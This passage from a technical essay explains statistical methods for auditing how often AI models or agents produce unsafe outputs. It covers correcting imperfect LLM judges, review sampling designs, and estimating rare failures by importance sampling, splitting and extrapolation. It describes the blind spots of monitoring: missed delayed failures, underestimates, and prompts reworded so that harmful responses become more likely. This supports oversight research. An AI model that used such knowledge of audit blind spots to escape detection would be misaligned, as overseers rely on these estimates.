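Suppose 200 of the 20,000 transcripts are unsafe, a rate of 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 180 of the unsafe transcripts and 990 of the 19,800 safe ones, or 1,170 in total (5.85%). The raw flag rate is nearly six times the true rate because there are so many safe transcripts that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

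An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the flags. If *p* is the unsafe rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the judge flags a share

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

of all transcripts. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

The corrected rate here is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085/0.85, or 1%. This formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

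The correction is exact if the judge's error rates are known exactly. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 1% and the auditor assumes a specificity of 95%, but the true specificity is 94%. The judge then flags 6.84% of transcripts, and the formula gives 0.0184/0.85, or 2.2%. If the true specificity is 96%, the formula gives a negative unsafe rate. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less. If the true sensitivity were 80% instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate would be 0.9%.

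When 1% of transcripts are unsafe, an error in the automated judge's estimated specificity distorts the estimated unsafe rate 99 times as much as an equal error in its estimated sensitivity. This is because specificity applies to the 99% of transcripts that are safe, while sensitivity applies only to the 1% that are unsafe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a related method when failures are rare, with mistakes about false alarms distorting the estimate far more than equal mistakes about missed failures.

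The auditor could measure the judge's specificity by reviewing 300 random transcripts. About 297 would be safe, enough to estimate the specificity to within about 2.5 percentage points. That uncertainty alone gives the unsafe rate a margin of error of 2.9 points. Counting the unsafe transcripts among the same 300 gives a margin of 1.1 points, so the auditor would do better to ignore the judge than to correct its results this way.

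*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a correction is worthwhile for showing that a failure rate is below a limit. Its test converts the limit on the failure rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate, then tightens it to allow for uncertainty about the judge's errors. For a limit of 2%, a true rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the paper's condition requires a specificity of nearly 99.6% before the test beats careful reviews alone. For a limit of 35% and a true rate of 30%, the 95% judge easily meets the condition.

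### Reviewing a random subset of what the judge has scored

It is better to measure the judge's average error directly, on the same transcripts that the claim is about. In a *two-phase design*, the judge scores every item, then a reviewer carefully examines a random subset. The estimate is the judge's average score over all items plus its average error in the subset, where error is the reviewer's score minus the judge's.

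Suppose the judge flags 5.85% of the 20,000 transcripts, and a random sample of 300 includes 18 flagged ones. Reviewers find 3 of the 18 unsafe and all 282 unflagged transcripts safe. The judge therefore has 15 false alarms and no misses in the sample, so it overstates the unsafe rate there by 15/300, or 5 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the judge's rate for all the transcripts gives an estimated unsafe rate of 5.85% − 5% = 0.85%.

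This still works if the judge is worse than the auditor believes. With a specificity of 94%, the judge would flag 6.84% of transcripts, but the random sample would also contain more false alarms. It would show an average overstatement of 5.84 points, so the estimate would average 1% rather than 2.2%.

The general form also allows for unequal chances of review:

estimated unsafe rate = (1/*N*) Σ [*mᵢ* + (*Rᵢ*/*πᵢ*)(*yᵢ* − *mᵢ*)].

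The sum runs over all *N* items. The careful verdict *yᵢ* and the inclusion probability *πᵢ* are as before, *mᵢ* is the prediction for item *i*, and *Rᵢ* is 1 if the item was in the review sample and 0 otherwise. Over repeated draws, *Rᵢ*/*πᵢ* averages 1, so the item's average contribution is *mᵢ* + *yᵢ* − *mᵢ* = *yᵢ*, however bad the prediction is.

That protection depends on the auditor controlling the sampling. If reviewers skip long transcripts, the recorded sampling probabilities are wrong, and the formula doesn't correct for that. The prediction for an item also must not depend on that item's own careful verdict. When the auditor uses the reviews to improve the predictions, the usual solution is *cross-fitting*, which splits the items into groups and predicts each group with a model fitted to the others. The reviewers' verdicts also have to be right, because the method corrects the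 automated judgments toward them.

### Prediction-powered inference and its relatives

Versions of this estimate have several names and differ mainly in the prediction they use. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the judge's verdict directly, counting each flagged transcript as 1 and the rest as 0. This calculation gave the 0.85%.

Taking flags at face value is a poor choice when most of them are false. If the random 300 had included 15 flagged transcripts instead of 18, with the same 3 unsafe, reviewers would have found 12 false alarms and the estimate would have been 1.85%. Three fewer false alarms would have more than doubled the estimate.

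The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's verdict by a weight λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here the best weight is about 0.15, because a flagged transcript has a 15% chance of being unsafe and an unflagged one has 0.1%. With that weight, the estimates from the two samples are 0.98% and 1.13%.

The general formula above is called *augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW). The prediction can use any information available for every item, such as the judge's score and the length of the transcript, and the probability of review can vary between items.

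Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods for random review at a uniform rate. In large samples, PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ matches the best precision any method can achieve without further assumptions. Their formulas show how many plain random reviews, with no judge at all, would give the same precision as 300 reviews combined with the judge's scores:

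| Method | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews alone | 300 | 300 |
| Rogan-Gladen, using error rates from the 300 reviews | 44 | about 720 |
| PPI | 61 | about 920 |
| PPI++ or AIPW | 344 | about 1,020 |

Every method gains from the judge when 30% of items are unsafe. When only 1% are unsafe, the first two corrections lose most of the value of the careful reviews, and the best one adds the equivalent of only 44 more careful reviews. An auditor who has decided on uniform review should therefore use the tuned version, which in large samples is never worse than the reviews alone.

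Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots, where the true rates were close to 50%. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they used human labels for a random tenth of each dataset, which was fewer than 50 comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. Intervals from the judges' uncorrected rates were narrower, but for three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, they never contained the true rate.

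Automated judgments need the correction even when the judge agrees closely with human reviewers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example in which a judge passed the usual check with "substantial agreement" but would have led a researcher to publish a false finding. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of false positives was highest where agreement was almost perfect.

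### How many reviews a judge can save

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the two-phase design into a planning formula. The auditor starts with *n**, the number of reviews the audit would need without a judge. The saving then depends on *R*², the squared correlation between the judge's predictions and the careful verdicts, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for one that predicts every verdict perfectly. If the judge scores *N* items and each has the same chance of review, the variance of the estimate equals that of *n** plain reviews when

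1/*n** = (1/*N*)[1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − *R*²)],

where π = *n*/*N* is the share of items reviewed. The first term in the brackets is the variance that would remain if reviewers read all *N* items, and the second is the price of relying on predictions for most of them. Solving for the number of reviews gives

*n* = *n**(1 − *R*²)/(1 − *R*² × *n**/*N*).

In Kim's example, the auditor wants the precision of 200 reviews and has a judge with *R*² = 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 items, 65 reviews are enough. If it scores only 400, the auditor needs 93. Even with unlimited judged items, the auditor needs 60 reviews, because scoring more items can't make up for the variation the judge fails to predict, so *n* can never drop below *n**(1 − *R*²).

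The auditor has to estimate *R*² from a pilot. If the pilot estimate is 0.7 but the true value is 0.4, the audit's estimate stays unbiased, but the 65 reviews give the precision of about 106 plain reviews instead of the planned 200. Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low *R*² or trying a range of values.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, reach the same rule for comparing machine-translation systems. When many more items are judged automatically than reviewed, the share of reviews saved is roughly the squared correlation between the difference in the two systems' automated scores and the difference in their review scores. A developer comparing two versions of an agent on the same scenarios should therefore check how well the judge identifies which version did better on each scenario. A judge that scores each version accurately on its own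 may still do this poorly.

### Why the savings shrink when failures are rare

Kim's example looks promising for the audit of 20,000 transcripts, but a safety auditor is unlikely to have an *R*² of 0.7. For a judge with yes-or-no verdicts, Shen and colleagues give the squared correlation as

*R*² = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)).

It depends on the unsafe rate as well as on the judge. In the table, the judge's sensitivity is always 90% and its specificity 95%, and only the unsafe rate changes. The last column gives the result of Kim's formula for 20,000 judged transcripts.

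| Unsafe rate | Share of flags that are correct | *R*² | Reviews needed for the precision of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 0.72 | 58 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.56 | 90 |
| 5% | 49% | 0.41 | 119 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.13 | 175 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.015 | 198 |

The same judge saves 142 of 200 reviews when nearly a third of transcripts are unsafe, but only 25 when 1% are. It therefore helps safety auditors less with rare behavior, which requires the most reviews. The precision of 200 reviews is also inadequate at a 1% rate, because the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points on either side, which is larger than the rate itself.

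The variance formulas are unreliable when a sample contains few unsafe transcripts. At a 1% rate, a random sample of 175 contains fewer than two on average, and about one sample in six contains none. In those samples, PPI++ finds no relationship between flags and unsafe transcripts, sets its weight to zero and returns an estimate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. The auditor should instead calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper bound from the reviews alone, as when the normal approximation fails for zero counts.

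At a 1% unsafe rate, this judge is still worth using because it finds 90% of the unsafe transcripts and leaves only 1,170 to search, although uniform review makes poor use of it. An auditor following Arawjo's rule of thumb would discard it, since the rule treats a judge as worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

### Judges that are no better than the model

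The squared correlation also limits how many careful reviews a weak judge can save. A judge may grade a model's answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. Its grade is then wrong exactly when its own answer is wrong. If the judge is no more accurate than the model on these questions, it misgrades at least as many answers as the model gets wrong. Under uniform review, such a judge cannot reduce the number of careful reviews by more than half.

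To see why, suppose the model fails on a share *p* of items, below 50%, and the judge flags failures at a higher rate than correct answers. The judge's errors are the failures it misses plus its false alarms. If these add up to at least *p*, the false alarms must be at least as numerous as the failures it catches, so at least half of its flags are wrong. The best such judge catches every failure and raises exactly one false alarm for each. Putting this into the formula for *R*² gives

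*R*² = (1 − 2*p*)/(2(1 − *p*)),

which is 0.44 at a failure rate of 10%, 0.495 at 1%, and always below one half. The share of reviews saved can't exceed *R*², so the auditor still needs more than half of them.

In a safety audit, the equivalent condition is that the judge misjudges at least as many transcripts as are unsafe. This condition is easy to meet when failures are rare. The judge in the running example is wrong on about 5% of transcripts, while a program that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 1%. As models improve, their failure rates may fall faster than judges' error rates, and this limit would then apply to more audits.

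The limit applies only when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the auditor does not know the judge's error rates in advance, and every item has the same chance of review. A judge that also reports how suspicious each transcript looks may provide more information, and the auditor can give some items a higher chance of review than others.

### Reviewing flagged transcripts at a higher rate

In the running example, a transcript that the judge flags has a 15% chance of being unsafe, so its verdict has a standard deviation of 0.36, compared with 0.033 for an unflagged transcript. Under the Neyman rule, the auditor reviews flagged transcripts at 11 times the rate of unflagged ones, which divides the 300 reviews into 122 flagged and 178 unflagged.

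Splitting reviews unequally between flagged and unflagged transcripts makes a large difference at a 1% unsafe rate. With 300 reviews, the estimated number of unsafe transcripts has a standard deviation of about 115 with random review and no judge, 107 with uniform review and the judge's scores, and 60 with the unequal split. Random review without a judge would need roughly 1,100 reviews to match the unequal split's precision. At a 30% unsafe rate, the best unequal split improves precision only as much as adding about 5% more reviews, because the verdicts vary almost as much among unflagged transcripts as among flagged ones.

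Kim finds a smaller benefit from reviewing groups at different rates. If the judge's *R*² is 0.8 in one group of items and 0.1 in the other, unequal rates reduce the total number of reviews by up to 12.9%. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction is barely 2%. Those calculations use the same spread of verdicts for both groups and vary only how well the judge predicts them, but the spread differs greatly between flagged and unflagged transcripts.

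As with the earlier stratified plans, the upper bound can be higher even though the standard deviation is smaller. If reviewers find 19 of the 122 flagged transcripts and none of the 178 unflagged ones unsafe, the bound is about 3.3%, compared with 2.6% for a plain random sample with three failures.

The best split also depends on rates that the auditor doesn't know. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes reviewing a random pilot first, using it to set the review rates for a second wave, and keeping every item's chance of review at or above a fixed minimum. In the paper's simulation with 20,000 runs, this plan did no better than uniform review, and both had a variance between 7% and 8% above the ideal. With 500,000 runs, the two-wave plan's variance was within 2% of the ideal. The simulation provides little evidence about rare failures because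 the possible gain was small, but it shows that a pilot can cancel the gain it is supposed to provide.

### Judge errors that change with the transcript

Many developers measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model, which avoids another round of careful reviews. Even if the judge never changes, its average error rates can change because a new model produces different transcripts.

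Suppose the judge has a specificity of 98% on short transcripts and 86% on long ones. If a quarter of the safe transcripts used to test it were long, its average specificity was 95%. Half of a new agent's safe transcripts are long, so the average falls to 92%. If the agent's true unsafe rate is 1%, an auditor who applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old specificity of 95% will estimate it at about 4.5%.

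Ameur and colleagues derive the general formula for this error. If the judge's average sensitivity and specificity were *Se*₀ and *Sp*₀ on the old transcripts and are *Se*₁ and *Sp*₁ on the new ones, the corrected estimate will be off by

[*p*(*Se*₁ − *Se*₀) + (1 − *p*)(*Sp*₀ − *Sp*₁)]/(*Se*₀ + *Sp*₀ − 1),

however many transcripts the judge scores. The formula follows directly from the Rogan-Gladen equation.

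Some evidence suggests that real judges change this much. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing transcripts with expert verdicts. Among the shortest third of transcripts, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successful runs. Among the longest third, which included runs cut off by a limit, they recognized 18% to 48%. Ameur's team did not rerun that analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length caused the difference.

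Their test compares four agents on semi-synthetic data, so it shows what can happen under plausible conditions rather than how often it does. The one-time correction used the judge's exact average error rates on the original transcripts. Even so, its estimate of an agent's success rate was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. It never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. AIPW with a random sample of careful reviews from each agent had a bias below 0.3 percentage points, and its intervals contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time.

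An auditor could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of transcript. When those rates were known perfectly, this worked about as well as random review in the same test, but learning them takes many careful reviews. Ameur and colleagues divided transcripts into 48 types by length, kind of task and number of tool calls, and used a type's error rates only if they had reviewed at least five successes and five failures of that type. Increasing the number of reviews from 600 to 4,800 raised the share of the new agent's transcripts covered by qualifying types from 21% to 80%, and reduced the average error from 18.8 points to 7.7. Careful review of a random 12% of the new agent's transcripts gave an error of about 2 points throughout. The paper doesn't state how many reviews that 12% represents, so the methods can be compared on accuracy but not on the number of reviews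 they need.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably correct for judge errors. If a judge is right 90% of the time on short transcripts and 40% on long ones, a majority vote over five independent runs is right about 99% of the time on short transcripts but only 32% on long ones. In theory, auditors can estimate the error rates of three different judges from the pattern of their agreements, without careful reviews, provided that each judge is better than chance and that the judges make mistakes independently. Judges built on the same underlying model probably don't make independent mistakes. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues found that the error of this method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' mistakes became more closely related, while random review of 10% of transcripts kept the error below 1 point.

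Reusing error rates can also reverse a comparison between two real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw grades placed it 12.7 points behind Qwen. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points (interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the effect of that difference.

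In Fiedler's test, PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that narrowly missed the true figure. Random review makes estimates right on average, but an estimate from any one sample can still be far off. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judge's error rates for them did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still wrongly showed Qwen clearly ahead. Finding no significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both models.

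### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

Auditors still have a good reason to want a model of the judge's errors. If the auditor in the running example knew that the judge's sensitivity was exactly 90% and its specificity 95%, the 300 reviews and the judge's scores together would be worth about 2,860 plain reviews. Feng and colleagues call the difference between this ideal and what auditors can achieve the *oracle gap*.

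Shen and colleagues try to close part of the gap by limiting the error rates the judge is allowed to have. Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, by finding the values within those limits that best fit both the careful reviews and the judge's flags. They set the limits from the reviews, using intervals with 75% probability. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that treated transcripts separately according to the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when reviews were scarce.

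If the bounds are wrong, the estimate will have a bias that more data won't remove. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the auditor fixes the specificity at 95% when it is really 94%. With 300 random reviews and 19,700 other judged transcripts, the estimate will center on about 2.1%, with a margin of 0.4 percentage points, so the interval will exclude the true rate. The careful reviews barely correct the estimate because the judge's scores far outnumber them.

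Bounds estimated from the reviews are safer but help less. After 300 reviews at a 1% unsafe rate, the 75% interval for the specificity is about 3 percentage points wide, which still allows a wide range of unsafe rates. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers fixed error rates, not bounds estimated from the same reviews, so the support for the practical version comes from experiments.

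A developer who tracks many models each week and wants the typical estimate to be close can sensibly aim for a lower mean squared error. A safety claim needs an upper bound that holds at the stated rate, and a small bias in the wrong direction can invalidate that bound. Careful review of a random sample from the model in question is therefore the better basis for a safety claim. Ameur and colleagues also recommend such a review as the default whenever there is a budget for human review, and they add a version for auditors who check results as they come in.

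Sometimes nobody can review a random sample, for instance because privacy rules prevent people from reading the transcripts. The auditor then has to rely on assumptions about the judge's accuracy, and should report the full range of unsafe rates consistent with those assumptions. If the evidence supports a specificity between 94% and 96% and a sensitivity between 85% and 95%, a flag rate of 5.85% is consistent with any unsafe rate from 0% to 2.3%.

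## Estimating behaviors too rare to appear in the sample

If 1 in 10,000 of an agent's runs is unsafe, the developer's 20,000 transcripts contain about two unsafe ones, and a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including either. An automated judge could search the whole set, but even if it found both, a count of two would be consistent with any rate from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a product that handles a million requests a day would produce about 100 unsafe runs daily.

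When the existing transcripts contain only two failures, a better method of choosing among them can't help much. The auditor has to generate new outputs in a way that either makes failures more frequent or shows how close the model came to failing. Researchers have tried several such methods, mostly on short answers from small open models, so these methods are further from routine use than the sampling plans described so far.

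### Rare responses and rare prompts

As with agents A and B earlier, the same low unsafe rate can come from *rare prompts*, on which the model often fails, or from *rare responses*, where the model has a small chance of failing on any prompt. Most models probably have some of each.

Importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation between models are all ways to study rare responses to a fixed prompt. They will not reveal a rare prompt that the auditor never tries. To account for such prompts, the auditor needs to search across prompts or use the tested prompts to forecast how bad the untested ones may be.

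Rare harmful responses turn up even in models with safety training. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models. They compared a single answer per request, in which the model always chose its most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers:

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
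|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge graded these answers and may have wrongly marked some as harmful. Even so, sampling one answer per request misses most of the requests that can draw a harmful response.

### Importance sampling

Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of outputs for each prompt. Importance sampling takes fewer because it draws them from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration:

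1. Draw *k* outputs from the altered model.
2. Judge whether each output is unsafe.
3. Give each unsafe output a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by *k*, counting safe outputs as zero.

In symbols, the estimate is

(1/*k*) Σ *hᵢ* × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *hᵢ* is 1 if output *xᵢ* is unsafe and 0 otherwise, *p* is its probability under the original model and *q* its probability under the altered one. The correction is the same in spirit as dividing by inclusion probabilities when choosing among existing items. A language model assigns a probability to every word it produces, so anyone with access to those probabilities can multiply them together to get *p* and *q*.

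Suppose the original model responds unsafely to a prompt once in 10,000 times, and the altered model does so half the time. If the alteration made every unsafe output more likely by the same factor, each would have a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 draws, the auditor would find about 250 unsafe outputs, and the estimate would be 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. In 95% of such tests, the estimate would fall within 9% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about five million outputs for the same precision, and 500 plain outputs would usually contain no unsafe ones.

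Real alterations don't raise all unsafe outputs equally. Suppose the model can fail openly, by complying at once, or in a delayed way, by refusing and then giving the harmful details anyway:

| | Open failure | Delayed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original model | 2 in 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 |
| Probability under the altered model | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Weight | 0.00004 | 0.08 |

The open failures contribute 0.00002 to the estimate, and each delayed failure adds 0.08/500 = 0.00016. About 61% of tests with 500 draws will contain no delayed failures, so their estimates will be a fifth of the true rate. Another 30% will contain exactly one, and their estimates will be 1.8 times the true rate, with nearly 90% of that coming from a single output. The estimates average to the true rate over many tests, but hardly any single test comes close to it.

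The result is worse if the altered model never produces delayed failures. Every test then gives about 0.00002, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.000018 to 0.000022, and more draws only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The effective sample size does not reveal the problem either, because all the weights are equal.

In theory, mixing in outputs from the original model removes this blind spot and makes the estimate unbiased again. If a tenth of the outputs come from the original, every form of failure can occur and no weight can exceed 10. But in a test of 500 outputs, the 50 from the original have only a 0.4% chance of including a delayed failure, so the estimate is still far too low in about 249 tests out of 250. When a delayed failure does appear, it adds 10/500 = 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true rate.

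### What tests of importance sampling have found

Angell and colleagues made each altered model by weakening the original's safety behavior and blending the weakened model with the original. They used a tenth of the requests to set the strength of the alteration and the blend automatically, picking the version whose unsafe outputs best matched the original's. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than plain sampling, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. They also needed fewer outputs to estimate rates of flattery and made-up facts on harmless prompts, but tested only 20 prompts for each.

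The evidence is stronger for rates around 1 in 1,000 than for the lowest rates. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 plain outputs per request. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, such a set contains no failures 37% of the time, and they excluded requests with no failures from the comparison. Some of their published estimates are far too low to check, including a chance of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

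Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, built a more reliable reference by sampling a billion short responses from a small Qwen model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts. They then chose 21 combinations of a prompt and a behavior, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A text search could recognize each behavior, such as swearing or including a Chinese character, so judge error wasn't an issue.

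The methods tested were instructions that asked for the behavior, changes to the model's internal activity like those of Angell and colleagues, and several kinds of retraining. None both took little compute and matched the original model's behavior closely. With 960 draws, the better instruction-based methods typically misestimated the rate by a factor of 20 to 90. The best method, which retrained the model on genuine examples of the behavior, was typically wrong by a factor of about four, or slightly over three when blended with the original model, but it used about four million model runs. Four million plain samples would contain about 40 examples of a 1-in-100,000 behavior, enough to estimate its rate to within about 30%, so an auditor who can do that many runs would do better to sample the original model and count the examples.

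Most of the errors were underestimates, which is the dangerous direction for a safety claim. Xun and colleagues explain this with a rule for the number of draws needed, which is roughly

*e*^*D*/*H*.

*H* is the share of the altered model's outputs that show the behavior. *D*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly those outputs cover the forms of the behavior that the original model produces, and is zero if the two match perfectly. On one swearing task, *D* was 3.1 for the retrained model and 25.1 for a selected instruction. If *H* is 0.1, the rule requires about 220 draws for the retrained model and 800 billion for the instruction. An auditor who takes far fewer draws will probably miss the heavily weighted outputs and report a rate that is too low.

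These results are much less encouraging than those of Angell and colleagues, perhaps because refusal is unusually easy to switch off. When Xun and colleagues changed the model's internal activity, they could always make it swear often enough for their test, but never got it to mention goblins or ChatGPT often enough. An auditor should therefore try the method on a common form of the behavior, where plain sampling can check it, before trusting it on a rare one. Auditors can also check the method by running it with two differently altered models. If the estimates disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one altered model is missing something.

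Long outputs make the problem harder because the weight is a product with one factor for each *token* (a word or part of a word). If an altered agent makes each token of a 10,000-token transcript 1% more likely, the transcript becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely. The responses in the main comparison by Xun and colleagues had at most 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that don't reason before responding. Neither test shows that importance sampling would work on the transcripts in the running example.

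### Splitting promising partial outputs

An auditor can also leave the model unchanged and devote more of the budget to outputs that seem to be heading towards failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that physicists developed to simulate rare molecular events.

Suppose the auditor starts 100 responses to the same prompt, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after a few words. Ten look promising, meaning they might lead to an unsafe response, and 90 look ordinary. The auditor then continues 50 responses from each group, copying some of the promising beginnings and dropping some of the ordinary ones. The 50 promising continuations split their group's total weight of 0.1, so each gets 0.002, while the ordinary ones get 0.9/50 = 0.018 each. If two of the promising responses end up unsafe and none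 of the others do, the estimated rate is 2 × 0.002 = 0.4%. In practice, the program pauses and regroups many times.

The estimate is right on average even if the auditor guesses badly about which beginnings are promising, because the original model generates every word and regrouping never changes a group's total weight. A bad guess still makes the estimate less precise. In the example, a single unsafe response from the ordinary group would add 1.8 percentage points to the estimate.

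Liu and colleagues tested this on a tiny model that writes children's stories, estimating how often a given opening led to a toxic story. The reference rate was 1.2 in 100,000, based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million. With 14,336 samples per test, their best version was as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping partial stories by their current toxicity score gave a less precise estimate than plain sampling, because a story's first few words are weak evidence of how it will end. The best version grouped partial stories by the model's internal activity at first and switched to the toxicity score later.

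Even that version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself. The published spread for Angell and colleagues' method was 3.7 in 100,000, compared with about 2.9 for plain sampling of the same size, so importance sampling made the estimates less precise on this prompt.

Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. On another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. They then estimated the new rate from the samples they already had. Estimates from the altered models were about 60% too low because those models had specialized in the original, narrower behavior. The splitting estimates that used the model's internal activity were within about 2% of the reference. An auditor who expects to revise the rubric has good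 reason to prefer a method that samples only the original model.

For agents, the simplest version of splitting is to restart runs from a critical moment, as Anthropic did with the GitHub attack. If 1 run in 1,000 reached that moment, the 83% attack rate in those replays would imply an overall rate of 0.083% by that route. The auditor would still need to estimate how often runs reach that moment, and other routes to an attack would need their own estimates.

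### Extrapolating from a less safe version

An auditor can also extrapolate from a less safe version of the model. The auditor blends its next-token predictions with those of the original in different proportions, measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the original alone. Suppose blends with 50%, 60% and 70% of the original comply 10%, 3% and 1% of the time. Compliance falls by a factor of about 3.2 with each 10-point step, so three more steps give a forecast of roughly 0.03% for the original, or 1 in 3,200.

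In a May 2026 test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the method was up to 30 times more efficient than plain sampling. The test used harmful requests that the model had never complied with in 100 runs, and the goal was to identify which of them would draw at least one compliant response in 100,000. This measures how well the method ranks requests by risk, which is easier than estimating how often the model complies with each one. The straight-line trend is also only an observation about one pair of models.

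The method can fail in the same way as importance sampling. Suppose a model calls its user a numbskull once in a million responses and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the less safe version says "numbskull" constantly but almost never "buffoon". As the less safe version's share of the blend grows, only "numbskull" becomes more common. The auditor sees a clean trend and forecasts that the original model will produce one insult per million responses, when the true rate is 11 per million.

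### Searching for rare prompts

An estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but plain sampling confirmed that the wordings with the highest estimates produced harmful responses more often.

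If the auditor can generate prompts from a known distribution, importance sampling works on prompts too. Arithmetic word problems built from templates are convenient because a program can fill in the numbers and check the answers. The auditor starts with random problems, shifts the sampling towards the kinds the model gets wrong, and repeats. Each failure then gets a weight equal to the problem's original probability divided by its probability under the shifted sampling.

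In tests on three language models, this method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling because a small share of the problems caused most of the errors. Models with nearly the same benchmark accuracy had substantially different failure rates. Such differences matter at high reliability, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time makes 100 times as many mistakes as one that is right 99.999% of the time. Safety auditors rarely have such a convenient setup, because nobody can write down the distribution of everything users will ask, and a program can't check most answers for harm as easily as it checks a sum.

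### Forecasting the riskiest prompt in deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) avoids the need for that distribution by sampling prompts and extrapolating from the riskiest ones. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as floods larger than any on record.

For each prompt in the sample, the auditor estimates *p*, the chance that the model's response will show the behavior, and converts it to a score

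*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

The auditor then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending the line to a share of 1 in *n* forecasts the score of the riskiest of *n* deployment prompts. Because the line is straight, the forecast −ln *p* for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in *n*.

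Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 prompts, and the riskiest has a 0.1% chance of failure. The tenth riskiest, which stands for the worst of a typical 100 prompts, has a 0.001% chance. The values of −ln *p* are 6.9 and 11.5, a ratio of 0.6. Using just these two points instead of all ten gives:

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the riskiest | Its chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
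| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8.3% |

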